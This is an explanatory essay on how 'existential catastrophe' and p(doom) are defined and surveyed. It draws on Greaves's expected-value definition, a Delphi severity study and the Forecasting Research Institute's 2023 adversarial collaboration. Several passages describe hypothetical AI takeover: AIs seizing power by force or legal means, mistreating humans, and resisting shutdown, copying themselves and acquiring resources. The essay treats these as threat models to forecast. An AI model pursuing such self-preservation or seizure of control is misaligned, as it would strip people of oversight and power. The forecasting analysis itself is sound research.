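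The dispute over the word "drastic" does not help her. The reachable universe contains about four billion galaxies. If each has around 100 billion stars, humanity would keep one star out of 400 billion billion. This loss far exceeds even the 99.999% threshold set by one reader, who argues that 1% of humanity's potential would still make an incredibly good future.

She reaches 92% only because she thinks the AIs would do nothing worthwhile with the other stars. AIs that humans built are also Earth-originating intelligent life, so if they filled the galaxies with happy and interesting lives, Bostrom's definition might not be met. If she expected this in half of the solar-system futures, her probability of existential catastrophe would fall to 53.5% (15% + 38.5%), while her p(doom) would stay at 15%.

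Participants disagree about how likely that is. One argued that AIs willing to spare the solar system must have some human-like values and would therefore do broadly good things elsewhere. Another expected them to spare it mainly because one star is a tiny fraction of the resources available to them. Sharing the galaxies would mean giving up far more, so AIs with only a faint concern for humans might spare the solar system and keep the rest. The second argument seems stronger to me, because a small kindness is weak evidence about what someone will do with everything else.

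The gap between definitions also affects how listeners understand public figures. Ben Mann of Anthropic told an interviewer that he put existential risk at 0 to 10%. That estimate was fairly ordinary if he meant extinction or something close to it. But if he was using Bostrom's definition, he was predicting that humanity will almost certainly keep most of its potential, which few people who study the subject would claim.

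### Five grades of severity

Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each of five levels of harm was, rather than asking about a single yes-or-no outcome. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, experts rated up to 24 kinds of AI risk, leaving out any they did not know about. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm over the next five years.

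The severity levels covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Severe harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilization-wide damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The scale covers a wide range of harms and lets an expert express uncertainty about how bad they will get.

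The financial threshold shows how hard it is to choose the levels. The catastrophic level was originally set at $10 billion or more, but in a pilot test, some risks turned out to cause more damage than that each year already. Research on global catastrophes also tends to use a threshold of $100 billion or more. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss falls into neither level.

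A larger problem is that the top level has no upper limit, so it includes both human extinction and a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. A reader cannot tell how much of that probability comes from mass death and how much from expensive cybercrime, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. A separate level for extinction would have made the estimate easier to interpret.

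Placing different harms on one scale also requires value judgements. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and concede that permanent authoritarian rule might rank with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Their scale did not cover harm to animals or AI systems. They asked about the welfare of AI systems anyway, but the experts found the scale hard to apply. The researchers warn against taking the low ratings to mean that the issue is unimportant.

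For consensus, the study required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. But it applied this rule only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. For severity, Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' probabilities. These averages are not evidence that the experts agreed, since the study reports sharp disagreement about how likely catastrophe is.

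### What finally happens, or what people could expect

Greaves examines two ways to define an existential catastrophe, a choice the other proposals mostly leave open. The first defines it by its actual results, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The second defines it by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

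Under a definition based on actual results, helping a stranger across the road would be an existential catastrophe if, through a long chain of accidents, it led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves thinks a person could accept this odd result, because nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and classifying the act this way gives no reason to stop helping strangers. But anyone who wants to exclude such cases by requiring a predictable result is already close to a definition based on expected value.

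That definition compares an event with immediate, painless human extinction. Write E(now) for the expected value of the future on present evidence, E(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)],

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would be a natural choice and 50% also reasonable.

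For example, a forecaster might give AI takeover a 20% chance and think that humans would overthrow the AIs in a quarter of those cases. She values a free future at 100 and both permanent AI rule and extinction at 0, and she thinks an overthrow would restore the full 100. The expected value after a takeover would be 25. Before anyone knows whether a takeover will happen, the expected value is 80% × 100 + 20% × 25 = 85. A takeover would therefore reduce the expected value from 85 to 25, a loss of about 71%.

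| Definition of existential catastrophe | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Actual loss of nearly all value | 15% |
| Loss of more than 50% of expected value | 20% |
| Loss of more than 90% of expected value | 0% |

The 15% is the chance of a takeover that humans never reverse. The 20% also includes takeovers that humans later reverse, because the outlook was terrible when each one happened. With the 90% threshold, no takeover is bad enough to count, because the chance of recovery is worth too much.

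Greaves uses a similar case against definitions based on lost potential. She imagines a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of ending. If potential means the best future still possible, humanity has lost none of it, because the dictatorship might fall. Yet most people would call its arrival a catastrophe. She concludes that potential, sensibly understood, amounts to expected value.

In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship uses AI to seize the world, and only its inner circle knows that it can never be removed. The public finds out years later. This makes the future look far worse, so a definition based on changes in people's expectations would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers a definition based on what an event would cause. The discovery does not cause the lock-in, so by this standard the catastrophe happened when the regime locked itself in.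 The distinction would matter for a forecasting question if the lock-in happened before the question opened and the discovery came afterwards.

Greaves's preferred definition is the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, judged on the available evidence and by what the event would cause. It carefully describes what people worried about existential risk have in mind, but it would make a poor forecasting question because judges would have to agree on the probabilities and values of whole futures. A definition based on actual results would require fewer probabilities, but judges might have to wait until the end of human history to apply it.

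### Whether one definition could pass all three tests

Permanence is the main obstacle to writing a definition that covers the feared outcomes and can be checked by observation. People fear takeover and disempowerment largely because they might last forever, and no observer in 2100 can check that. A definition that doesn't require permanence will count a loss of control that lasts six months. Requiring a fixed period instead, such as twenty years without human control, makes the event observable, but nobody can confirm it until the twenty years have passed.

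Different values can prevent people from agreeing about the prosperous but powerless future. Two people living in it might agree that nobody is poor, that AI systems make every important decision and that no election can change this. One thinks humanity has lost what mattered most, and the other is glad to be rid of politics. They will disagree about whether humanity has lost its potential, but both will say that humans can no longer overrule the AI systems, though the second may resent seeing this called a catastrophe.

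So a question can be neutral about whether an event happened, but its designer still makes a value judgement by choosing that event over others. Greaves describes this practice of replacing evaluative language with a description that picks out the cases someone believes matter. She is unsure that it helps people who disagree about values. They can agree on which events count and disagree about how bad those events are, or the reverse, and she thinks neither is clearly better for discussion. Agreement on which events count is clearly better for a survey, though, because researchers can then average the answers.

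No definition considered here passes all three tests, and better drafting is unlikely to produce one because of the conflicts over permanence and values. Joining several outcomes with "or", as the Forecasting Research Institute did with extinction and civilizational collapse, covers more cases, but readers then cannot tell which outcome a respondent had in mind. Separate questions about observable events keep that information. The forecaster from the beginning, who gives extinction 10%, takeover 30% and any existential catastrophe 38%, could report the first two figures in answer to two fairly clear questions. Those answers would leave out only the 8% she gives to permanent losses without takeover or extinction, which observers would also find hardest to recognise.

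## A shared definition in practice: the 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, gave 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk the same definition of existential catastrophe and asked them how likely AI was to cause one by 2100. They spent eight weeks looking for the reasons their answers differed. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to summarise each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and the institute announced the findings in a forum post, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024).

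### Who took part and what they did

The eleven sceptics came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers expected each concerned participant to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

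The organisers therefore chose people whose estimates would be far apart, so the initial gap is weak evidence of how much experts and forecasters disagree in general. In the earlier tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Those estimates differed by a factor of about eight, while the new groups' initial estimates differed by a factor of 250.

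The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's position. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

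Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. Participants and organisers came up with about 250, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick ten-minute forecasts and four for more careful forecasts taking about an hour.

### How the definition came about

For the purposes of the study, an existential catastrophe meant at least one of these:

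- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years.
- The human population falls below one million and stays there for at least a million years.

The second and third events, which the researchers called unrecoverable collapse, had to begin before 2100. World output in 2022 was around $100 trillion, so the economic threshold requires a loss of about 99%.

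Josh Rosenberg, who led the report, explained the choice in an online discussion of the results. The team had wanted to stay closer to Toby Ord's idea of existential catastrophe, which also covers an "unrecoverable dystopia" and, more generally, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They interviewed experts and tried several drafts, but could not write satisfactory resolution criteria for either, especially for lost potential. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them.

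Nobody could check the million-year requirement either. But the thresholds were useful because they gave all the participants the same event to think about, without anyone having to judge what counts as a dystopia. However, the definition includes only one of the three imagined futures in the previous section, the one with a few thousand survivors, and only if their descendants stay below a million. It excludes the prosperous but powerless future and the one in which humanity keeps only the solar system.

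### The forecasts before and after

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. This fall makes the groups look closer to agreement than they were, because much of it came from a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the sceptics' median. The ratio of the means barely changed, from about 53 to 52.

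Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but few credited the debate. Three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One better understood how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The sixth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which counted as a fall in risk under the study's definition, although that participant may have been just as worried as before. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

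### The takeovers that the definition missed

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Rosenberg that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He thought the economy would grow enormously after a typical takeover and that whoever held power would keep some humans around. In that case, neither output nor population would fall below the study's thresholds.

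Suppose a forecaster shares this view and puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI takeover, in the broad sense, at 40%. Asked the study's question, she would answer

40% × ¼ = 10%.

If the same ratio held for the concerned group, its final median of 20% would correspond to 80% under the broad definition. The ratio may not hold for the sceptics, so a broader definition could have moved the groups further apart or closer together. Greenblatt also guessed that extinction alone was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, which would bring the 40% down to 8%.

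He described five futures that he would call existential catastrophes but that don't meet the study's definition. The table below compares that definition with two alternatives. One comes from another question the institute asked participants, about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The other is Greenblatt's suggested sign of a takeover, that the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to.

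| Future | Counts under the study's definition? | Over 60% dead within five years? | AIs could easily kill or torture humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs seize the world by force, killing up to billions, but many people survive | No | Depends on the death toll | Yes |
| AIs gain control of an AI company, then a powerful country, then the world, without mass killing | No | No | Yes |
| AIs win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up with most of the power and wealth | No | No | Yes |
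| AIs keep people alive for purposes of their own and mistreat them | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| AIs kill nearly everyone, freeze some of the survivors and later let humanity recover | No | Yes | Yes |

Greenblatt accepted that people might not find the second and third futures so bad, since everyone alive could have a full life with reasonable resources. He still counted them as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose nearly all of its long-run potential.

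Rosenberg replied that the definition seemed to capture much of the risk that the concerned participants saw. Their median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity was 32%, not far above the 20 to 25% they gave to existential catastrophe. This suggests that they expected most disasters on that scale to end in extinction or permanent collapse, and Greenblatt acknowledged that they seemed to disagree with him. But the comparison covers only outcomes in which many people die. A participant who gave a further 30% to bloodless takeovers could have answered both questions identically, so the study can't show how much of the group's concern the definition left out.

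The institute had tried to cover takeover by asking for the year in which participants would agree that AI "has displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens". The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Greenblatt found these answers hard to interpret because the event could include people following good advice from AI systems that served their interests, or gradually merging with AI. Rosenberg agreed that the wording was highly imperfect. He thought a better question would have to describe AI control of resources and power, and he found Greenblatt's suggestion helpful.

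Greenblatt then added a second requirement, that the AIs in control be either unintended successors or intended successors that turned out to be importantly misaligned. To test for misalignment, he suggested asking whether the people who had appointed the AIs would later think it much better to have kept control or to have built better-aligned AIs. He regretted that the wording had to be so complex.

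The addition is needed because trusted AIs that run the world well could also easily kill everyone, but it makes the event harder to observe. If the people who appointed the AIs are dead, or the AIs have persuaded them that all is well, a judge would have to guess what those people would have thought with better information. Like Christiano's definition of takeover, the extra clause also makes judges decide whose values count. A survey could avoid this by asking separately whether AIs have the power and whether anyone chose to give it to them.

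### How much of the gap came from the wording

All the participants used the same definition from their first forecast, and a 250-fold gap remained, so confusion about the meaning of "existential catastrophe" was not the main cause of their disagreement. The study cannot show how much disagreement a definition removes, because it had no comparison group answering a loosely worded question about p(doom).

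It does show how the gap changes with the question:

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | about 20 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

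The first two questions have the same deadline, so comparing them shows roughly what happens when the definition no longer requires near-total or permanent destruction. The ratio falls by a factor of five, because some sceptics thought that AI might kill billions but that killing people in remote places would be very hard. The difference in percentage points grows, however, so whether the broader question brought the groups closer together or drove them apart depends on which measure is used.

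The third question covers extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The groups nearly agree on this question. Because it changes both the outcome and the deadline, readers can't tell from the numbers alone which change matters more. But Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. One sceptic said that his view of the risk would differ substantially for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

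A simple disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century cannot explain the gap. Asked about AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 90%. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, dividing by these figures gives rough conditional probabilities of 23% and 0.13%. The ratio is about 170, slightly larger than before. (The median person on one question may not be the median person on another, so the calculation is only approximate.)

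This seems to conflict with the account of the tournament participant mentioned earlier, who traced the main disagreement to whether AI would be transformative this century. But "transformative" can be as ambiguous as "doom". When the institute asked whether annual economic growth would exceed 15% before 2070, the concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. The groups agreed that AI would be able to do most intellectual work by the end of the century, but strongly disagreed about whether it would transform the economy a few decades earlier. Even assuming such growth, their median probabilities of existential catastrophe were 26% and 0.5%, a ratio of 52.

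### Explanations other than the wording

Another possible explanation was that the two sides hadn't understood each other. After the earlier tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for AI risk. In the new study, each group listed the best arguments for the other side, and the lists largely matched the arguments that side gave itself. The sceptics knew, for example, that the concerned group worried about instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

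Unfamiliarity with the arguments may matter more among people who haven't spent 80 hours on the subject. In February 2025, Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. The causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the concepts. Even if unfamiliarity makes experts less worried, it can't explain why two groups who both know the arguments disagree.

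Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of a widespread species unlikely. The concerned participants pointed out that less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents, had often gone extinct because humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems actually behaving dangerously.

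The best crux illustrates the last difference. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. Participants estimated the chance that by the end of 2030 METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world. For one typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, the forecasts were:

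| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Catastrophe if they do | Catastrophe if they don't | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

They begin 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the difference grows to about 30.3 points, and if not, it shrinks to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's views into a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected difference is about

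22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

Learning the answer should thus remove about one point of disagreement, or roughly 5%, mostly because Yael would become less worried if 2030 passed without the abilities appearing. No other question would clearly remove more, and many well-known topics would remove less. In each group, faster US economic growth before 2030 would not change the median member's forecast.

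Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether superforecasters would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI to at least 5%. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not change their own forecast if the researchers did so.

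The choice of participants may not fully explain the lack of movement in their views. In the online discussion, one reader argued that if careful forecasters study a long argument for weeks and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably weak. Another replied that the organisers had picked those forecasters for their low estimates. The earlier tournament did not select its superforecasters for scepticism about AI, yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. Large changes of mind are not the norm when opponents collaborate in other fields either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had done so, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted,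 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies the premises behind disputes over AI risk as definitional, factual, causal or moral. A shared definition directly addresses only the definitional premises. In the institute's study, most of the remaining disagreements seem to have been causal, such as whether capable AI systems would develop dangerous goals and whether society would stop them in time. The definition helped by making those disagreements visible. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate policy rarely state what they believe about the risk to begin with, and that the earlier tournament was meant to make those beliefs explicit.

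### Same words, different events

People can also read the same carefully worded crux question in different ways. Suppose a survey asks how likely catastrophe would be if, by 2030, an AI system had resisted being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine a minor incident that barely meets the resolution criteria. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such differences may be one reason the cruxes explained so little.

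Poor resolution criteria could also make an important subject look irrelevant. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered to the risk, yet the median member of each said four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030 would not change their forecast. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Another complained that everything depended on who decided what counted as a demonstration, which made his forecast "essentially meaningless".

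The prompt for conditional forecasts was ambiguous too. Participants had to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe if a crux resolved positively, but the prompt didn't specify whether to consider only the effects of that event or also what it would reveal about the world. Suppose the United States passes strict AI regulations by 2030. They might reduce the risk, but their passage might also mean that AI had done something frightening enough to force lawmakers to act. A forecaster could therefore think the regulations would help and still raise her estimate of the risk if they passed. The researchers believe that most participants took into account what the event would reveal, so readers can't infer from the conditional forecasts whether participants thought regulation would help.

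## Fixing the time horizon and the conditions

The two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about when AI would become dangerous, so setting the deadline at 2100 probably widened the gap between them. A shared definition could instead use a period that begins when AGI arrives, or several calendar dates in the same survey, or it could keep a single calendar date.

### A calendar date

Researchers often choose 2100 as the end date. A commenter on King's essay connected this habit with Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which estimated the risks humanity faces this century. The commenter had only a "vague sense", however, that others had adopted Ord's framing. Another reader found that most conversations about p(doom) concern the next ten years or less. The LessWrong critic of the term asked whether "this century" means the 74 years left until 2100 or the next hundred years.

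An exact date such as 31 December 2100 removes that ambiguity, but the period it covers shrinks every year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and thinks the risk is the same every year. If she answers the same question in 2050, having learned only that no catastrophe has happened yet, she will say 14%. A reader might conclude she had become less worried. Asking about "the next ten years" in every survey keeps the period the same length, but each survey asks about different years.

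### Converting one horizon into another

Readers often want to compare a ten-year estimate with an estimate for the whole century. To convert her 20% into a ten-year figure, they need to know how she spreads the risk over time. If the yearly risk r is constant, then

(1 − r)⁷⁴ = 0.8, so r ≈ 0.3%,

and the risk over the first ten years is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ ≈ 3%. But if she thinks half the risk falls in the first decade, her ten-year figure is 10%.

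Converting an estimate for a shorter period into one for a longer period is even less reliable. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. If we take it as exactly 10% and assume the same yearly risk until 2100, the chance by then is 54%. If all the danger comes in the first decade, the chance by 2100 is still 10%.

A constant yearly risk describes some dangers better than others. McAleese uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). State risks, such as asteroid strikes, build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, while step risks are concentrated around a single event. McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk because, soon after it arrives, either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent later ones.

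If that is right, converting an estimate from one time horizon to another requires a forecast of when the dangerous systems will arrive. For example, two forecasters might both give an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 25% chance that its arrival quickly leads to catastrophe, which puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. If one gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and the other gives it 8%, their ten-year estimates of catastrophe are 10% and 2%.

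### A period after AGI

One way around this problem is to count the years from the arrival of AGI. Christiano did something similar when he estimated the chance of a badly damaged future within ten years of powerful AI. People who disagree about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2080 can still compare their answers to such a question.

People have to agree on when AGI arrived before they can judge a question about the ten years after it. If observers disagree for five years about whether a system qualifies as AGI, they will also disagree about when the ten years end. If AGI never arrives, nobody can resolve the question. A short period also excludes slow disasters. Someone who expects people to hand over their influence to AI gradually, over fifty years, could honestly report a very low risk for the first ten.

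### Several dates at once

A survey can instead ask about several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100. A reader of King's essay described people who doubt that current language models will lead to AGI but expect AGI to be hard to align when it comes. They might put the chance of doom at 1% by 2030 and 50% by 2100. Either number alone would give a poor idea of what they believe.

Asking about several dates also shows how each forecaster spreads the risk over time. If a forecaster answers 1% for 2030, 9% for 2050 and 20% for 2100, she puts 8 percentage points of risk between 2030 and 2050 and 11 points between 2050 and 2100. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* similarly recommends reporting forecasts of when AI will be able to do every job with two points on the distribution, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, rather than only the median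 year.

Asking about several dates seems the best of these options for a survey, since it needs neither an agreed definition of AGI nor an assumption about how risk is spread over time. However, it takes respondents longer than asking about one date.

### Which moment has to fall before the deadline

A catastrophe may take years, so a question also has to specify which part must happen by the deadline. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the time when AIs are visibly in charge and the time when everyone is dead. If these happened in 2097, 2101 and 2110, a question about catastrophe "by 2100" could resolve either way.

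The ambiguity has already caused confusion. In November 2026, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. One reader asked whether this meant something concrete, such as AI systems preventing people from shutting them down. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something like gradual disempowerment. Someone who means the point of no return may be describing an event that nobody notices at the time.

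Death and visible takeover are easier to date. Another solution is the institute's definition of collapse, which required only that the fall in population or output begin before 2100.

### Separating the arrival of AGI from its danger

A commenter on King's essay proposed replacing p(doom) with two numbers, the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Two forecasters who expect no AI catastrophe without AGI can reach the same overall probability by different routes:

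| | AGI by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by then | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 40% | 20% |

A survey that recorded only their 20% estimates would make the two appear to agree. But if both became certain that AGI would arrive by 2100 and learned nothing else, the first would raise her estimate to 25% and the second would raise his to 40%.

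Another commenter doubted that the split makes the estimate more reliable. Forecasters of sports or markets can draw on many similar events and lose money when they are wrong, whereas doom would happen only once, and those who warn of it don't expect to be alive to profit if they are right. The commenter found an explanation of how some development raises or lowers the risk more convincing than any number. This is a fair objection to treating the two factors as measurements, but the split can still show where two people disagree, even if both are badly wrong.

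The probability of catastrophe given AGI may depend on when AGI arrives. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence created that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He stressed that both figures were very uncertain. On his model, the probability would be 40% for a superintelligence created in 2032 and 20% for one created in 2052.

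Suppose those two dates are equally likely and any catastrophe follows at once. The chance of catastrophe is 40% given arrival by 2040, but 30% given arrival by 2100, which is the average of the risks for the two dates. The unconditional risk still rises, from 20% by 2040 to 30% by 2100. The conditional figure falls because the 2100 deadline also includes the later, safer arrival date. Survey questions about the chance of doom "given AGI" therefore need to specify the latest arrival date that counts.

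### What counts as AGI

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a more demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

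A looser definition of AGI raises the estimated chance that AGI arrives but usually lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe if it does. For example, a forecaster might put the overall chance of catastrophe at 20%. If she gives AGI an 80% chance under a demanding definition, her estimate conditional on AGI is 25%. If she gives it a 95% chance under a looser definition, her conditional estimate falls to about 21%, even though she is no more optimistic about safety.

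The demanding definition also excludes some systems that could cause a catastrophe. A company might lose control of a powerful system before selling it, or while it was still too expensive to meet the definition. If such cases account for 3 of the forecaster's 20 percentage points, multiplying the probability of AGI by the probability of catastrophe given AGI gives only 17%. A survey that uses the split should therefore also ask about catastrophe without AGI, or choose a definition loose enough to include every system that could cause a catastrophe.

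Another approach is to describe the condition in more detail instead of using the term AGI. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how AI progress would accelerate and how it would affect society under several scenarios.

### A median year with a condition attached

Readers can easily overlook the condition attached to a forecast, as a Forecasting Research Institute survey shows. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen if it did. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

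So 2050 is not the year by which the experts thought AGI had an even chance of existing. If one person held all the median views, her probability for 2050 would be

80% × 50% = 40%.

She would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. We can roughly estimate that this happens around 2057 by drawing a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065. However, the question was whether the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after a system first met the definition.

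A mistake about the date carries over into any estimate of catastrophe. Someone who reads the result as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, and thinks AGI has a 25% chance of quickly causing a catastrophe, will calculate a 12.5% risk of catastrophe by that year, when the correct figure would be 10%.

The institute states the condition clearly in its text, but many readers will remember only the heading above it, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and omits the 80%.

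### Risk with present techniques

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* proposes a different split, between p(doom) "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" and p(doom) all things considered. Here "all things considered" means accounting for every way the future might go, rather than deferring to other people's opinions. The proposal uses two numbers because how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it are separate questions.

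Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that somebody builds superintelligence soon with techniques like today's, and thinks this would end in catastrophe 90% of the time. She gives a 60% chance to its arrival later this century with much better techniques, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case. In the remaining 20% of futures, nobody builds it and AI causes no catastrophe. Her overall estimate is

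20% × 90% + 60% × 10% = 24%.

Readers need both the 90% and the 24% to know that she considers present techniques disastrous but expects people to improve on them.

Published estimates can differ for the same reason. McAleese compares his 50% estimate for a superintelligence created in 2022 with Ord's 10% for unaligned AI this century. Ord's estimate accounts for the serious effort humanity will probably make to reduce the risk. With no alignment work at all, McAleese thinks the chance could be 90% or higher. These figures may reflect similar views of how hard the problem is but different assumptions about how much work people have done on it.

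A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could drastically overestimate the risk. The commenter accepted hypothetical questions in general, but predicted a series of frustrating conversations in which one person quotes the answer and another takes it as a forecast of what will happen on the current course. Some people's answers to the hypothetical question are extremely different from their forecasts.

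The first number's error as a forecast depends on when superintelligence arrives. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If superintelligence followed within months, its makers would probably use something close to today's techniques. For someone who expects superintelligence in 2060, the "present techniques" condition will almost certainly never be met.

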